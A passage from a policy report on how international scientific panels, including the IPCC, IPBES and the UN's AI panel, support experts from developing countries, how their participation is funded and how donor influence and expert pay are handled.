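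The UN Panel could copy this idea on a small scale. Seven to nine assistants would be enough to give one to each member at a developing-country institution that may be short of money. Paying the assistants would matter, because unpaid posts exclude people who need a second income, and such people are likely to be more common in the countries the scheme is for.

### Journals, training and support staff

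Providing journal access costs less than hiring an assistant. During the IPCC's fourth assessment, the technical support unit for physical science persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access to international journals. The IPCC meant to extend this to all authors in the fifth assessment, but the mitigation group managed to provide only a database. That shortfall led the IPCC to set up a library service for the sixth assessment, with support from the UN Environment Programme.

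Each arrangement covered appointed authors in general, not just those from developing countries. That makes sense, because an author with a good university library loses nothing when others get access too. But a subscription doesn't help an author whose internet connection is too slow to download the papers. Nobody has reported how often authors used these services, though this would be easy to measure.

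Training addresses a different problem, which is that new authors, unlike experienced ones, don't know how an assessment works. IPCC support units have taught authors how to review a large literature, use the IPCC's standard terms for degrees of certainty and talk to journalists. The secretariat has also begun to brief government delegates before plenary meetings, and some developed countries run their own sessions.

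IPBES also trains people who have not yet joined an assessment. BES-Net, a UN-led network on biodiversity, advertised a week-long workshop in November 2025 on the German island of Vilm, where young researchers could learn how to take part in IPBES. The German government hosted it.

Authors from the IPCC's sixth assessment told Hughes and colleagues that professional training was essential for managing teams with so many backgrounds and expectations. This is good evidence that training is needed, but not that existing courses meet the need. Training also leaves overworked authors with less time for their chapters, as a week on Vilm would.

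The technical support units may be the most valuable help. Each has five to ten staff who coordinate authors, enforce deadlines and check drafts. These staff have mostly worked for the co-chair from a developed country, so according to Hughes and colleagues there is now more effort to provide staff for the other co-chair too.

The developing country's government is supposed to pay for those staff, which is the weak point of the arrangement. A co-chair from a middle-income country with a strong science ministry may get a good team, while one from a poor country may get nobody. Stott and colleagues found a related problem at IPBES, where support units sometimes start late and their knowledge is lost when they close at the end of an assessment.

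The UN Panel has avoided part of this problem because UN staff support it, rather than a unit at one co-chair's university. The panel therefore relies less on either co-chair's contacts, though UN staff may know less of the technical literature than a unit inside a research institute would.

### Fellowships for early-career researchers

IPBES has offered fellowships to early-career researchers since 2015. The fellows write parts of a chapter alongside the senior authors and are credited in the chapter's citation. This gives them more responsibility than the IPCC's chapter scientists had, who were assistants and mostly did technical checks. Each fellow also has a senior expert as a mentor and attends training workshops.

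IPBES does not pay its fellows or its other experts. It covers the cost of attending selected meetings for fellows from developing countries and economies in transition. Fellows from developed countries must pay their own way or ask their employers to pay. Fellows spend up to 15% of their working time on the assessment, and their employers bear the cost of that time.

Under IPBES's *Call for nominations of fellows for the second global assessment* (2025), candidates should be around 35 or younger and preferably no more than five to seven years past their degree. They must apply in English and be nominated by a government or any relevant organisation. Allowing organisations to nominate helps people whose government has a poorly run contact point. The age limit is only a guideline, but it could put off people who came to research late because they first had to earn a living.

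By mid-2024 the programme had taken 131 fellows. IPBES lists their nationalities, and 81 fellows (62%) have at least one from a developing country: 30 from Asia, 28 from Africa and 23 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Developing countries' share of the fellows is about 0.7 times their share of the world's population. For Africa the ratio is 1.1, the same as on the UN Panel when its members are counted by nationality in the same way.

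For most fellows, the list also names the nominating organisation. At least 14 of the 81 were nominated by organisations in developed countries, such as Stanford University, Michigan State University or the Canadian government. One German biodiversity research centre, iDiv, nominated fellows from Kenya, Nigeria and Honduras. Eight of the 28 African fellows (29%) had nominators in developed countries. Most of these eight were presumably already studying or working abroad, with better libraries and more experienced supervisors than the other African fellows had.

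The IPBES fellowship programme gives researchers experience and contacts they lack. Fellows learn how an assessment works by helping to write one, and they meet the people who will choose authors for the next one. For someone from a university with no history in IPBES, those contacts may be more useful than the training.

Evidence of longer-term results is limited. IPBES describes former fellows as a pool of experts for later assessments but does not say how many have become lead authors. Some alumni stay involved: Abigail Lynch, an American former fellow, is listed among the 12 experts who reviewed IPBES in 2025. A peer-reviewed study, *Building capacity for the science-policy interface on biodiversity and ecosystem services*, examined the fellows and the strategy's outcomes, and pointed out needs that IPBES had neglected.

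Stott and colleagues found that ten years of fellowships had not ended the imbalance among IPBES's experts. Participants in their review still thought that developing countries were often more poorly represented. This finding is based on perceptions, gathered through a survey with 195 valid responses and through interviews and discussions with more than 110 people. Pacific island states hardly featured in the survey. It would be unfair to blame the fellowships for most of the imbalance, because 131 junior researchers cannot change who governments nominate for senior roles.

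The reviewers faced some of the same barriers. IPBES had chosen them for regional balance, and they worked as volunteers. Some had poor internet connections or could not access the group's software. They also did most of their work in English, which they thought might have limited what some members could contribute.

The programme's biggest weakness is that it relies on employers to give researchers time voluntarily. A research institute in Germany can let a junior scientist spend six hours a week on an assessment, but a university that is short of teachers may sign a researcher's nomination form and then give her no time off from teaching to take part.

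### Scholarships and laboratories

The forms of support described so far work only if there are already trained researchers. Where there are few, a panel or donor has to invest in training years before an assessment begins.

The IPCC has done this on a small scale, using its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money to start a scholarship programme for scientists from developing countries who want to do advanced research on climate change. The programme addresses the shortage of trained people, which travel funds cannot reduce. Hughes and colleagues describe its purpose but give no results. The rise in authors from the Global South since 2007 is poor evidence that the programme worked, because many other things changed over those years.

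The IPCC also affects research indirectly, because its reports point out gaps in knowledge and funders sometimes pay for studies to fill them. But in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024), IPCC chair Jim Skea said that steering the world's scientific work was beyond the IPCC's mandate and capacity. He wanted the panel to include a wider range of literature and aim for equal numbers of participants from developed and developing countries.

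For AI, the best example of long-term investment is AI4D, the network of African laboratories that IDRC runs with the British foreign ministry. It funds research and training at public universities, so a grant can help students and junior staff as well as the laboratory's leader. A well-run laboratory can remove several barriers at once by giving its leader assistants, colleagues to cover for her and local studies to cite.

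Three leaders of AI4D laboratories now sit on the UN Panel, according to IDRC. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende leads one at Makerere University in Uganda, and Vukosi Marivate leads one on African languages at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. The third is Tegawendé Bissyandé, whose centre, CITADEL, is at the Université Virtuelle du Burkina Faso.

They are three of the UN Panel's eight African members. The overlap is greater among people who mainly work in Africa. Nakatumba-Nabende and Marivate are the only members whose main jobs are at African universities, and both lead AI4D laboratories.

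Bissyandé told AI4D that CITADEL had shown how investing in local talent "yields dividends far beyond national borders". He may be right, but three appointments cannot prove it. The question is how much the funding changed each researcher's chances:

effect of funding = chance of a seat with funding − the same researcher's chance without it

There is no way to observe whether the UN would have chosen the same laboratory leaders without AI4D's funding. AI4D presumably chose them because they were already among the strongest researchers in their countries, and the UN's selectors were looking for the same thing. Selectors with similar criteria often choose the same people, so the overlap could have occurred even if AI4D's funding had no effect on the UN's choice. The success story also comes from AI4D and its funders, who have an interest in telling it.

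There are still good reasons to think the funding mattered. A laboratory produces papers and trained students, and it makes its leader easier for selectors in New York to find. Without funding, Nakatumba-Nabende might have had less to show or might have taken a job abroad. I don't know how large the effect was, but AI4D could estimate it by comparing the laboratory leaders it funded with applicants it narrowly rejected, and counting how many in each group later joined an international panel, published widely or left Africa.

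Even if AI4D's funding has a large effect on who gets appointed to the UN Panel, that is not direct evidence of whether its researchers have more influence once they are on the panel, which has existed for less than a year.

### Does a formal mandate help?

Capacity building is one of IPBES's four functions, alongside assessments, policy support and communication, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). The IPCC has no such function. Comparing the two is the closest available test of whether a panel's mandate should include capacity building.

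IPBES has a task force on capacity building, with its own technical support unit, and a standing fellowship programme. At the IPCC, support has depended more on individual initiative, so the help authors received varied with their working group and who was running it. In the fourth assessment, the physical science group got its authors free access to journals. In the fifth, it decided against having chapter scientists, while the other two groups recruited them.

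Even without a mandate, the IPCC has a task force on developing-country participation that regularly surveys members. Its findings have led to changes such as a larger bureau with more regional balance. Skea told African Arguments that nearly two thirds of the bureau now come from developing countries. Bureau members know researchers in their regions and can suggest names when a government nominates nobody.

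A mandate also does not guarantee money or attention. Stott and colleagues found that IPBES's work on capacity building, data and policy support needed stronger leadership and more predictable resources. Crowded plenary agendas have left governments less time to discuss how these tasks fit together. IPBES's leaders must now draw up a costed plan to carry out the review's recommendations, but governments will not consider it until their next session in the second half of 2027. The United States has announced that it will leave IPBES, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked other members to consider the financial consequences.

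A mandate seems to make support steadier and easier to plan, but it has not been proven to make participation more equal. The two bodies also differ in age, subject and budget, so even a clear difference in their results would be hard to attribute to the mandate.

The UN created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in 2025 (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*). Governments included capacity building among its functions after developing countries pressed for it. The panel is too new to have results, but it may eventually provide another comparison.

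The UN Panel falls somewhere between these models. Danish points out that, under its terms of reference, the Panel should "contribute to informing and improving capacity-building efforts" on AI. Its members are thus expected to supply evidence that helps others build capacity, but the terms do not provide for building the members' own. Danish wants the Panel to call for resources so that developing countries can take part in international meetings on AI, but he does not ask for support for its members either.

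The UN provides members with help from its own staff, but it has published no scheme offering them research assistants, fellowships, training or journal access. Some members may have private arrangements with their employers or the secretariat. Publishing any such arrangements would help people decide whether to apply for the next term, especially those whose employers can offer no support.

### Does support for individuals speed up emigration?

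Critics of capacity building worry that it helps talented people leave. A fellowship gives a young researcher foreign contacts, a well-known mentor and a credential that universities abroad recognise. If she uses these to move, a department with three machine learning teachers loses a third of them.

A third of the UN Panel's members from developing countries mainly work in developed ones, which shows why people take the risk of emigration seriously. But the figure doesn't show why those members moved, and most emigrants leave for a degree or a job, not because they once helped write an international report.

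The 14 IPBES fellows with nominators in developed countries had probably moved before they applied, so the fellowship probably did not cause them to leave. But it may have given scarce places to people who had already left, which critics should also dislike. We know much less about the other 67 fellows. IPBES could fill this gap by publishing where its alumni work five years after they finish.

Some kinds of support also give researchers little reason to emigrate. IPBES fellows keep their jobs and spend a small part of the week on an assessment, and chapter scientists worked from their own institutions. A scholarship for several years of study abroad is more likely to lead researchers to stay there, since people build careers and families where they study. I expect differences in salary and computing power between Kampala and Zurich to affect whether researchers leave far more than a few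 trips to author meetings do, though nobody seems to have measured this for panel experts.

Defenders of individual support add that emigrants often keep working with colleagues at home. Bissyandé is a good example, but an unusually visible one, because funders' press releases don't feature researchers who move away and lose touch with their old departments.

Refusing to support individuals would not by itself strengthen any institution. If a lecturer from Dakar misses a meeting in Madrid, the lecturer's university is no better equipped as a result. The objection is stronger when donors must choose between people and institutions within a fixed budget, because money spent on scholarships abroad is then not available for local posts and equipment.

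Donors can partly avoid that choice by supporting individuals through their employers. If a panel pays a university to release a member from other duties and hire a local assistant, the member gets time for the panel's work and the university gains staff. AI4D's laboratories take a similar approach over a longer period. Institutional funding also carries risks, since a laboratory can depend heavily on one founder or donor and shrink when either leaves. And a new research centre takes too long to set up to help a member whose report is due in a few months.

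### How the kinds of support compare

The cost levels below are rough rankings per researcher, not prices.

| Support | Main barrier it removes | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel money | Cost of attending meetings | Low to medium | Moderate for attendance, weak for influence |
| Research assistants | Lack of time for searching and checking | Medium, or low with volunteers | Moderate for saving authors' time, none for regional balance |
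| Journal access | Paywalls | Low | Weak, with no published figures on use |
| Training and mentoring | Unfamiliar procedures | Low | Weak, mostly participants' opinions |
| Staff for the developing-country co-chair | Reliance on the other co-chair's staff and contacts | High | Weak, mostly interviews and observation |
| Early-career fellowships | Lack of experience and contacts | Low if unpaid | Moderate for bringing in newcomers, weak for later careers |
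| Scholarships | Shortage of trained researchers | Medium to high | Weak, with no comparison group |
| University laboratories | Weak institutions and a lack of local research | High | Suggestive, with three UN Panel members but no comparison group |

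## Who pays for participation, and what influence comes with the money?

The UN General Assembly gave the UN Panel 40 members and a yearly deadline, but no budget. In paragraph 10 of the founding resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates", using offices across the UN system. In paragraph 11, it encouraged governments, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions. The contributions may pay for travel by people from developing countries and are supposed to be disclosed publicly.

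In UN budget language, "existing resources" means no new money. The UN's regular budget comes from assessed contributions, the dues that member states must pay. The Secretary-General can therefore lend the UN Panel only staff already paid for by those dues or by the budgets of agencies such as UNESCO. He also had fewer people to lend by the time the Panel's members took office, six weeks into 2026. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion for that year, and the UN planned to abolish 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025).

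The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credited 21 UN staff in its preliminary report. Nine were rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office, and three came from United Nations University to help with editing and drafting. Two handled fundraising and logistics, which suggests that existing resources were not enough.

Paragraph 11 is vague about whom donors may support. It mentions travel support for "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries", which fits diplomats attending the Global Dialogue better than scientists attending UN Panel drafting meetings, because the Panel's members do not represent anyone. But the paragraph also invites gifts for the UN Panel's "effective functioning", so donors can still pay for members' travel. By the same reading, they could pay for research assistants or even fees. No member is entitled to any of this,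 so applicants cannot count on it when deciding whether to apply.

The Assembly was also stricter with members than with donors. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but paragraph 11 sets no criteria for who may donate. An AI company could pay for the travel of the people who assess its products, as long as the donation was made public.

### What governments considered in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution. They began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a list of points for building a draft, and then issued five drafts. CADE summarized the first two in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

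| Date in 2025 | Text | Staff support | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Elements paper | A secretariat within the UN | No mention |
| 19 March | Zero draft | A secretariat using three named UN bodies | No mention in CADE's summary |
| 15 May | First revision | No mention in CADE's summary | No mention in CADE's summary |
| 4 June | Second revision | "Within existing resources" | Voluntary, with no duty to publish |
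| 24 June | Third revision | Unchanged | Voluntary and public |
| 17 July | Fourth revision | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 26 August | Resolution | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of these texts proposed membership fees, a trust fund or a dedicated budget, although for the March and May drafts this relies on summaries. Governments therefore seem never to have written down a funding plan, though a delegation may have suggested one orally during the negotiations.

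The promise of staff did change. CADE describes the March draft as asking for a secretariat that would provide "the necessary support". By June the wording was "appropriate Secretariat support", within existing resources. Delegations had held eight readings in between, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. In a United Nations (2025) letter, the negotiators told delegations that they had based the June draft on governments' edits and on compromises between them. The limit on resources presumably came out of those negotiations, or at least survived them.

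In the revision of 24 June, the UN General Assembly negotiators tightened the rules on openness by adding a requirement to publish gifts and by requiring, rather than encouraging, candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Governments were evidently worried about who might influence the UN Panel, and they responded with disclosure rules, which cost very little.

Developing countries had the most to gain from funded seats, but their main bloc had other priorities. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, put "robust and inclusive capacity-building provisions" first (Group of 77, 2025). It also mentioned the nomination process, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuity of both bodies, but not money for the members.

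### Four donors and no figures

In the preliminary report, the UN Panel's secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It said the UN Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. By this account, the UN Panel depended on gifts within five months of its appointment.

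The donors gave money and help in kind, such as staff or a venue. On the day of the appointments, Spain's representative offered to host the first in-person meeting, according to the UN record, so the three-day meeting in Madrid in April was probably part of Spain's contribution. The members did the rest of their work on the preliminary report in more than 60 online meetings, which need no flights or hotels.

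A week after the report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised how little it disclosed about its funding. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the public knew the donors' names but not the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind. They said this was not evidence of capture, but found it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI power should rely on three rich governments and a fund rooted in technology wealth. Dignum supported the project, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

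Their complaint about undisclosed amounts is hard to rebut. The Assembly asked for contributions to be made public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of four donors' names barely meets that request. Without the amounts, an outsider cannot tell whether Germany gave $20,000 or $2 million, or whether the UN Panel could survive the loss of any one donor.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing on political control. They thought it unclear whether governments could filter the findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries, but the panel had already ruled out UN review in its FAQ. The FAQ contains no funding figures.

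They also wanted a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy agenda. The firewall is partly in place, since the three people who help with drafting answer to the members on content and to their university on administration. But the UN office also raises the money, so its staff have a reason to keep donors happy.

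Nobody has shown that any of the four donors changed a sentence of the report. Donors are more likely to influence what the UN Panel can do than what it concludes. A government that offers a venue decides where members meet and which visa rules apply to them. A foundation that likes thematic briefs might pay for another one but not for someone to cover a member's teaching. Together, choices like these can determine who takes part, even when each one seems harmless.

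### Dues, trust funds and host governments

Among the older assessment bodies, the UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, has the steadiest funding. The General Assembly created it in 1955 to assess the effects of atomic radiation, and it draws on the UN's regular budget. Velasco and colleagues list stable funding among the reasons it has kept its scientific authority for nearly seven decades.

Dues are still subject to politics, because the Assembly has to approve the budget and member states have to pay on time. Under the UN Charter, a government loses its vote in the Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years' dues, so a large contributor can hold back well over a year's payments without losing its vote. Withholding dues is a poor way to punish one committee, since the shortfall affects the whole organisation. If the UN Panel now asked for its own budget line, it would be an easier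 target than UNSCEAR, because the line would be new, the UN is cutting posts, and the United States, the largest contributor, voted against the appointment of the Panel's members.

Dues have funded UNSCEAR's secretariat for decades, but this stable funding has not made the body balanced either. Only 31 states can take part, and Velasco and colleagues describe its early work as dominated by perspectives from the Global North.

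The IPCC and IPBES rely much more on trust funds, accounts that hold contributions for stated purposes. Donors decide each time whether to give. Velasco and colleagues warn that the IPCC's dependence on voluntary donors may affect its priorities or timetable, and that IPBES has to raise funds constantly. They give no example of a donor changing a finding.

Such a fund can depend on very few donors. The secretariat of the UN's climate treaty, the UNFCCC, runs a trust fund that helps delegates attend negotiations. The UNFCCC (2025) reported that seven governments contributed $2.14 million between January and 25 August 2025. Denmark gave 68% of the total and Azerbaijan 19%. If Denmark had spent its money elsewhere, the fund would have lost about two thirds of these contributions, and the delegates who lost travel support as a result would have had no say in the decision.

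The International AI Safety Report relies on a host government instead. The UK Government provided the secretariat for the 2024 interim report and housed it in its AI Safety Institute. One person from Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, worked alongside the British staff. A single government can set up such an office quickly, without a UN vote, and it keeps the experience for later reports. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, expected the institute to draw on its work for the first full report when it prepared the next.

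But a single government can also close the office in one spending review. While it pays, it chooses the staff, and it had a large part in choosing the subject because the report grew out of its own summit. A government that cared more about AI in farming had no comparable way to get that assessed. The chair's control over the text protects the findings from the host government, but it does not broaden the range of subjects the report covers.

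Changing the host would not be simple, partly because a host that all sides trust may be unable to pay. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, thought the international network of AI safety institutes was a logical successor to Britain, but one with an uncertain future. It also found that the OECD had a strong record of similar work but a somewhat exclusive membership, and that the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, had less geopolitical baggage but weaker funding.

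### The IPCC's budget dispute

A dispute at the IPCC in late 2026 shows that a government can use funding as leverage even if it contributes little. In early December, after three days of online meetings, member governments approved about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million) so that the IPCC could continue its work and its authors could meet. La Nación reported that the underlying disagreement was over when to publish the next assessment.

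Dozens of countries in Europe, Africa and the Pacific want the results to be available from 2028, in time for a UN review of climate policies. A group led by Saudi Arabia, India and Russia wants to wait until 2029, arguing that some developing countries need more time to analyse the data. But support for the earlier date is strong in Africa and the Pacific, which include many of the countries with the fewest climate scientists, so not all developing countries accept the argument about limited capacity.

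According to a French diplomatic source, opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They dropped the proposal when they faced a coalition from five continents and China joined the majority. France favours the earlier date, and the other side might call a partial budget ordinary caution. The governments have still not agreed on a date and will discuss it again in Singapore in March.

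IPCC governments decide by consensus, so a country that contributes little can hold up money that others are willing to give. The attempt failed this time because enough governments resisted it, but no rule prevents another attempt next year.

The UN Panel is not exposed to this tactic, because no assembly of governments votes on its budget. It might have been under a proposal by Morse and colleagues for a council of 40 states that would make recommendations on financing and approve the final report. The council would have decided by a two-thirds majority, which is harder for a few governments to block than consensus, but governments would still have had a regular occasion to bargain over money.

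Governments have a different way to influence the UN Panel. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during a review in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The members' first full report will therefore come out only a few months before the governments it affects consider the Panel's future.

### The Global Fund for AI

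Far larger sums are under discussion for national AI capacity. In July 2025 the Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report divides countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that build large models (tier 4). The fund would mainly help countries in tier 0, and some in tier 1, acquire basic skills, computing power, data, models and a national strategy. With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, it could move a group of these countries up a tier in two to four years.

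Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The Secretary-General also suggested that technology platforms might donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Passengers have to pay that charge, whereas platforms could stop donating at any time.

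In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of the range, and compared it to less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He named no donors or pledges. In November he still described the fund as something he had proposed, so it would be unwise to rely on its money. He had cautioned in his 2025 report that several announcements of money for AI capacity had no clear source of funds.

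Even a fully funded Global Fund would probably do little for members of the UN Panel, because its grants would go to national programmes. Uganda, which is landlocked and one of the UN's least developed countries, would be a likely recipient, and a member at Makerere University might gain better computing facilities. Brazil, India and South Africa, where other members work, would have lower priority. The plan includes no money for members' flights, assistants or teaching cover.

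A government could try to include such costs, because the plan counts international collaboration as part of a country's basic capacity. But the member would then depend on her own government for money while serving in a personal capacity, and the UN Panel's rules are meant to avoid that kind of tie. A small, separate account would avoid this dependence. It need not be expensive by comparison, since the whole sum that IPCC governments argued over is about 0.4% of the Global Fund's target.

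The larger fund would have problems with influence too. Donors would sit on its steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries, while independent technical panels judged the proposals. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* also raises concerns about gifts from dominant technology firms, including free computing. A laboratory that builds its courses and software around one company's donated cloud service may find it costly to leave when the donation ends.

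### Would safeguards help?

Publishing how much each donor gives is the easiest reform. The UNFCCC lists its donors and their contributions in dollars on a single page, and the UN Panel could quickly do the same for its four donors. Reporting help in kind takes a little more work, because someone has to estimate the value of a venue or a seconded employee. Any conditions need publishing too, since a small gift with conditions may matter more than a large one without them. Publication lets everyone see when a fund relies on one donor, as the climate travel fund did on Denmark, although it would not have reduced that dependence.

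Tucker and colleagues also want donors to pool their gifts instead of earmarking them for chosen purposes. Pooling makes it harder for a donor to favour one topic or one member. It would improve travel funding, because the secretariat could spend the money where members' need was greatest. It can do little about help in kind, since a donated conference hall in Madrid cannot pay for a flight from Kampala. It also would not have prevented the IPCC dispute, in which governments were arguing over the total and not over the purpose of anyone's gift.

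Capping each donor's share is probably the worst way to protect a small fund's independence, though it is the most tempting. If the UNFCCC had barred any government from providing more than a quarter of its travel fund in 2025, Denmark and Azerbaijan would both have exceeded the limit. Unless other donors had given more, the fund would have shrunk by 72%, from $2.14 million to about $590,000, leaving less money for the delegates it exists to help.

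The same 25% cap works much better when there are many donors. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) shows $37 million from 19 donors in the first eight months of 2026. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave a third of it, and private foundations together gave half. The cap would have affected only Bloomberg and cost the fund about 10% of that money. The UN Panel has four known donors, so all four would have to give exactly the same amount to meet the cap, and the Panel needs more donors before it can limit any donor's share.

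Multi-year commitments would protect better against sudden pressure. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi have made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank has sold bonds against those pledges to raise the money early. A simpler arrangement would be enough for the UN Panel. If donors made pledges for the members' full three-year term and paid them into one account at the start, no donor could threaten to withdraw just before an unwelcome report. At the IPCC, a reserve large enough for a year of meetings would have made the proposal for a partial budget much less threatening, provided governments had agreed in advance that the secretariat could spend it.

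## Are panel experts paid now?

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are not paid for their work. Neither the Panel's founding resolution nor its FAQ mentions pay, but the United Nations wrote in its 2025 open call: "This is a non-remunerated position." The call did not estimate the hours involved or mention travel costs.

The resolution does not rule out donor-funded fees, but the members applied for an unpaid post. The UN would have to change the terms of that post before it could spend donations on fees.

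The sentence in the call matches a rule that the General Assembly has applied to its experts, with exceptions, since 1948, so it probably doesn't reflect a decision about AI.

### The UN's rule on honoraria

In 1948 the UN General Assembly agreed that payments to experts serving in an individual capacity were for subsistence, not a fee for services. The Assembly's *Comprehensive study of the question of honoraria payable to members of organs* (1976), prepared by the Secretary-General, covers the later history. By 1957 the Assembly had reduced the possible payments to two. Every eligible expert could receive a subsistence allowance at a uniform rate, and a few could also receive an honorarium. In 1961 the Assembly reaffirmed that members of UN bodies who serve in a personal capacity should normally receive only travel and subsistence.

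In 1968 the General Assembly applied the same approach to individuals whom a UN body appoints for a special study or a temporary task. They would get an honorarium only if the relevant resolution explicitly provided for one, and only after the Assembly's budget committee had examined the proposal. Under rules like these, a post is unpaid if the resolution creating it doesn't mention pay. To pay the UN Panel's members from the UN budget, governments would have to agree on an exception.

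In 1976, the International Law Commission, which helps develop and codify international law, paid ordinary members $1,000 a year and its chair $2,500. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, paid the same rates. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 then is about $6,000 today, which is still very little for a body that meets every year and expects its members to prepare.

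Other officers earned far more. The chair of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines the UN's spending, received $25,000 a year. The chair of the International Civil Service Commission, which deals with the pay and conditions of UN staff, received $50,000, and its vice-chair received $45,000. The commission chair's pay would be roughly $290,000 in today's money, so the UN has been willing to pay some independent experts a full professional salary.

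The large payments went to people who could not easily keep another job. The Commission's chair and vice-chair worked full time. The budget committee wanted its chair to put its work first, and he received his honorarium only if he was not actively working for his government or another body. The Secretary-General wanted the honorarium to be large enough to keep the chair from depending too much on other income.

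The drug board's much smaller honoraria came from a similar argument. When the Assembly first authorised payments to the board's two predecessors in 1954, it noted that members could not hold any office that made them directly dependent on their governments. The UN had ruled out one of the usual employers, so it offered members some money in return.

The small honoraria did not replace a salary. The Secretary-General described many of them as token recognition of a sacrifice of time or income. In 1975 the chair of the International Law Commission complained that special rapporteurs, the members who prepare its detailed studies, spent far more on their reports than they received. The drug board's president also complained that his members lost income because the treaty barred them from other posts. The Secretary-General had proposed raising ordinary members' honoraria from $1,000 to $1,500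 and chairs' from $2,500 to $4,000, but the Assembly kept the old rates.

Other parts of the UN system separated expenses from pay less strictly. In 1976 the World Health Organization paid no honoraria, but gave members of its expert committees a subsistence allowance 40% above the standard rate. The International Atomic Energy Agency paid members of its Scientific Advisory Committee, which met once a year for three to five days, $100 a day plus one and a half times the usual allowance. An allowance that exceeds the price of a hotel and meals is in effect a small fee. These examples are 50 years old and may not describe what the agencies do now, but a body that cannot call a payment a fee could still offer a higher allowance.

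### One dollar a year

The UN General Assembly later took away most of the small honoraria. Its resolution of 27 March 2002, *Comprehensive study of the question of honorariums payable to members of organs*, set the payments for members of six bodies at one US dollar a year, starting on 6 April. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

Three of the six were treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts that monitor whether governments comply with human rights treaties. These three cover children's rights, discrimination against women, and civil and political rights. The others were the International Law Commission, the International Narcotics Control Board and the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard employment disputes. The cut applied to no other treaty bodies, presumably because their members received no honorarium.

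The Assembly gave no reasons in the resolution. The only clue is its request that the Secretary-General report on the resulting budget changes and on "related transfers in respect of the provision of Internet services". This is weak evidence, but governments may have wanted to spend some of the savings on internet access.

The General Assembly may have chosen a dollar a year rather than nothing for legal reasons. The International Law Commission's statute entitles its members to a special allowance and lets the Assembly set the amount. The 1961 drug convention entitles the drug board's members to "an adequate remuneration as determined by the General Assembly". A dollar a year is a payment determined by the Assembly, but it is clearly not adequate.

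The law commission objected within months. Its chairman, Robert Rosenstock, asked governments to review the decision to cut honoraria to what he called a symbolic sum, according to a United Nations meeting summary. In the International Law Commission's *Letter dated 13 August 2002 from the Chairman* (2002), he stressed that the decision especially affected special rapporteurs in developing countries. The 1975 complaint suggests a reason. If rapporteurs use their honoraria to pay for preparing reports, the loss matters most to those whose universities cannot provide an assistant or a good library.

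The list of six did not include the International Civil Service Commission or the chair of the budget committee. The Assembly had cut payments to experts who mostly had other income, and this resolution did not affect the full-time posts.

The UN Human Rights Council also has special rapporteurs, whose role differs from that of the law commission's. They investigate a country or a subject such as torture or freedom of expression, make official visits and report publicly. The UN pays them no salary but covers official travel and provides some staff support. Many are professors or lawyers who do this work alongside their jobs, and a mandate can last six years.

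### The earlier UN advisory body and the Safety Report

Before the UN Panel existed, the Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how countries should govern the technology. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. The members served in their personal capacity for 12 months from 26 October 2023.

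It is unclear whether the group's members received a fee. UN custom suggests that they did not. But the Assembly wrote its rule mainly for bodies and individuals appointed by UN organs such as the Assembly, and the Secretary-General set up this group, so the rule alone does not show whether its members were paid.

Pay for work on the International AI Safety Report is harder to summarise because its contributors have different jobs. The secretariat's staff work on the report as part of a salaried job.

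Civil servants whom governments nominated to its advisory panel presumably do the work on their government salaries, while nominees who are professors may do it on top of a full teaching load. Most of the senior advisers are in the same position as the professors.

It is unclear whether the British government pays the writers and the chair fees, reimburses their employers, or does neither. Most of the writers had an institution that might keep paying them while they wrote, but the two independent writers would have worked at their own expense unless they received a fee or a grant.

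### Fees for some tasks at the EU panel

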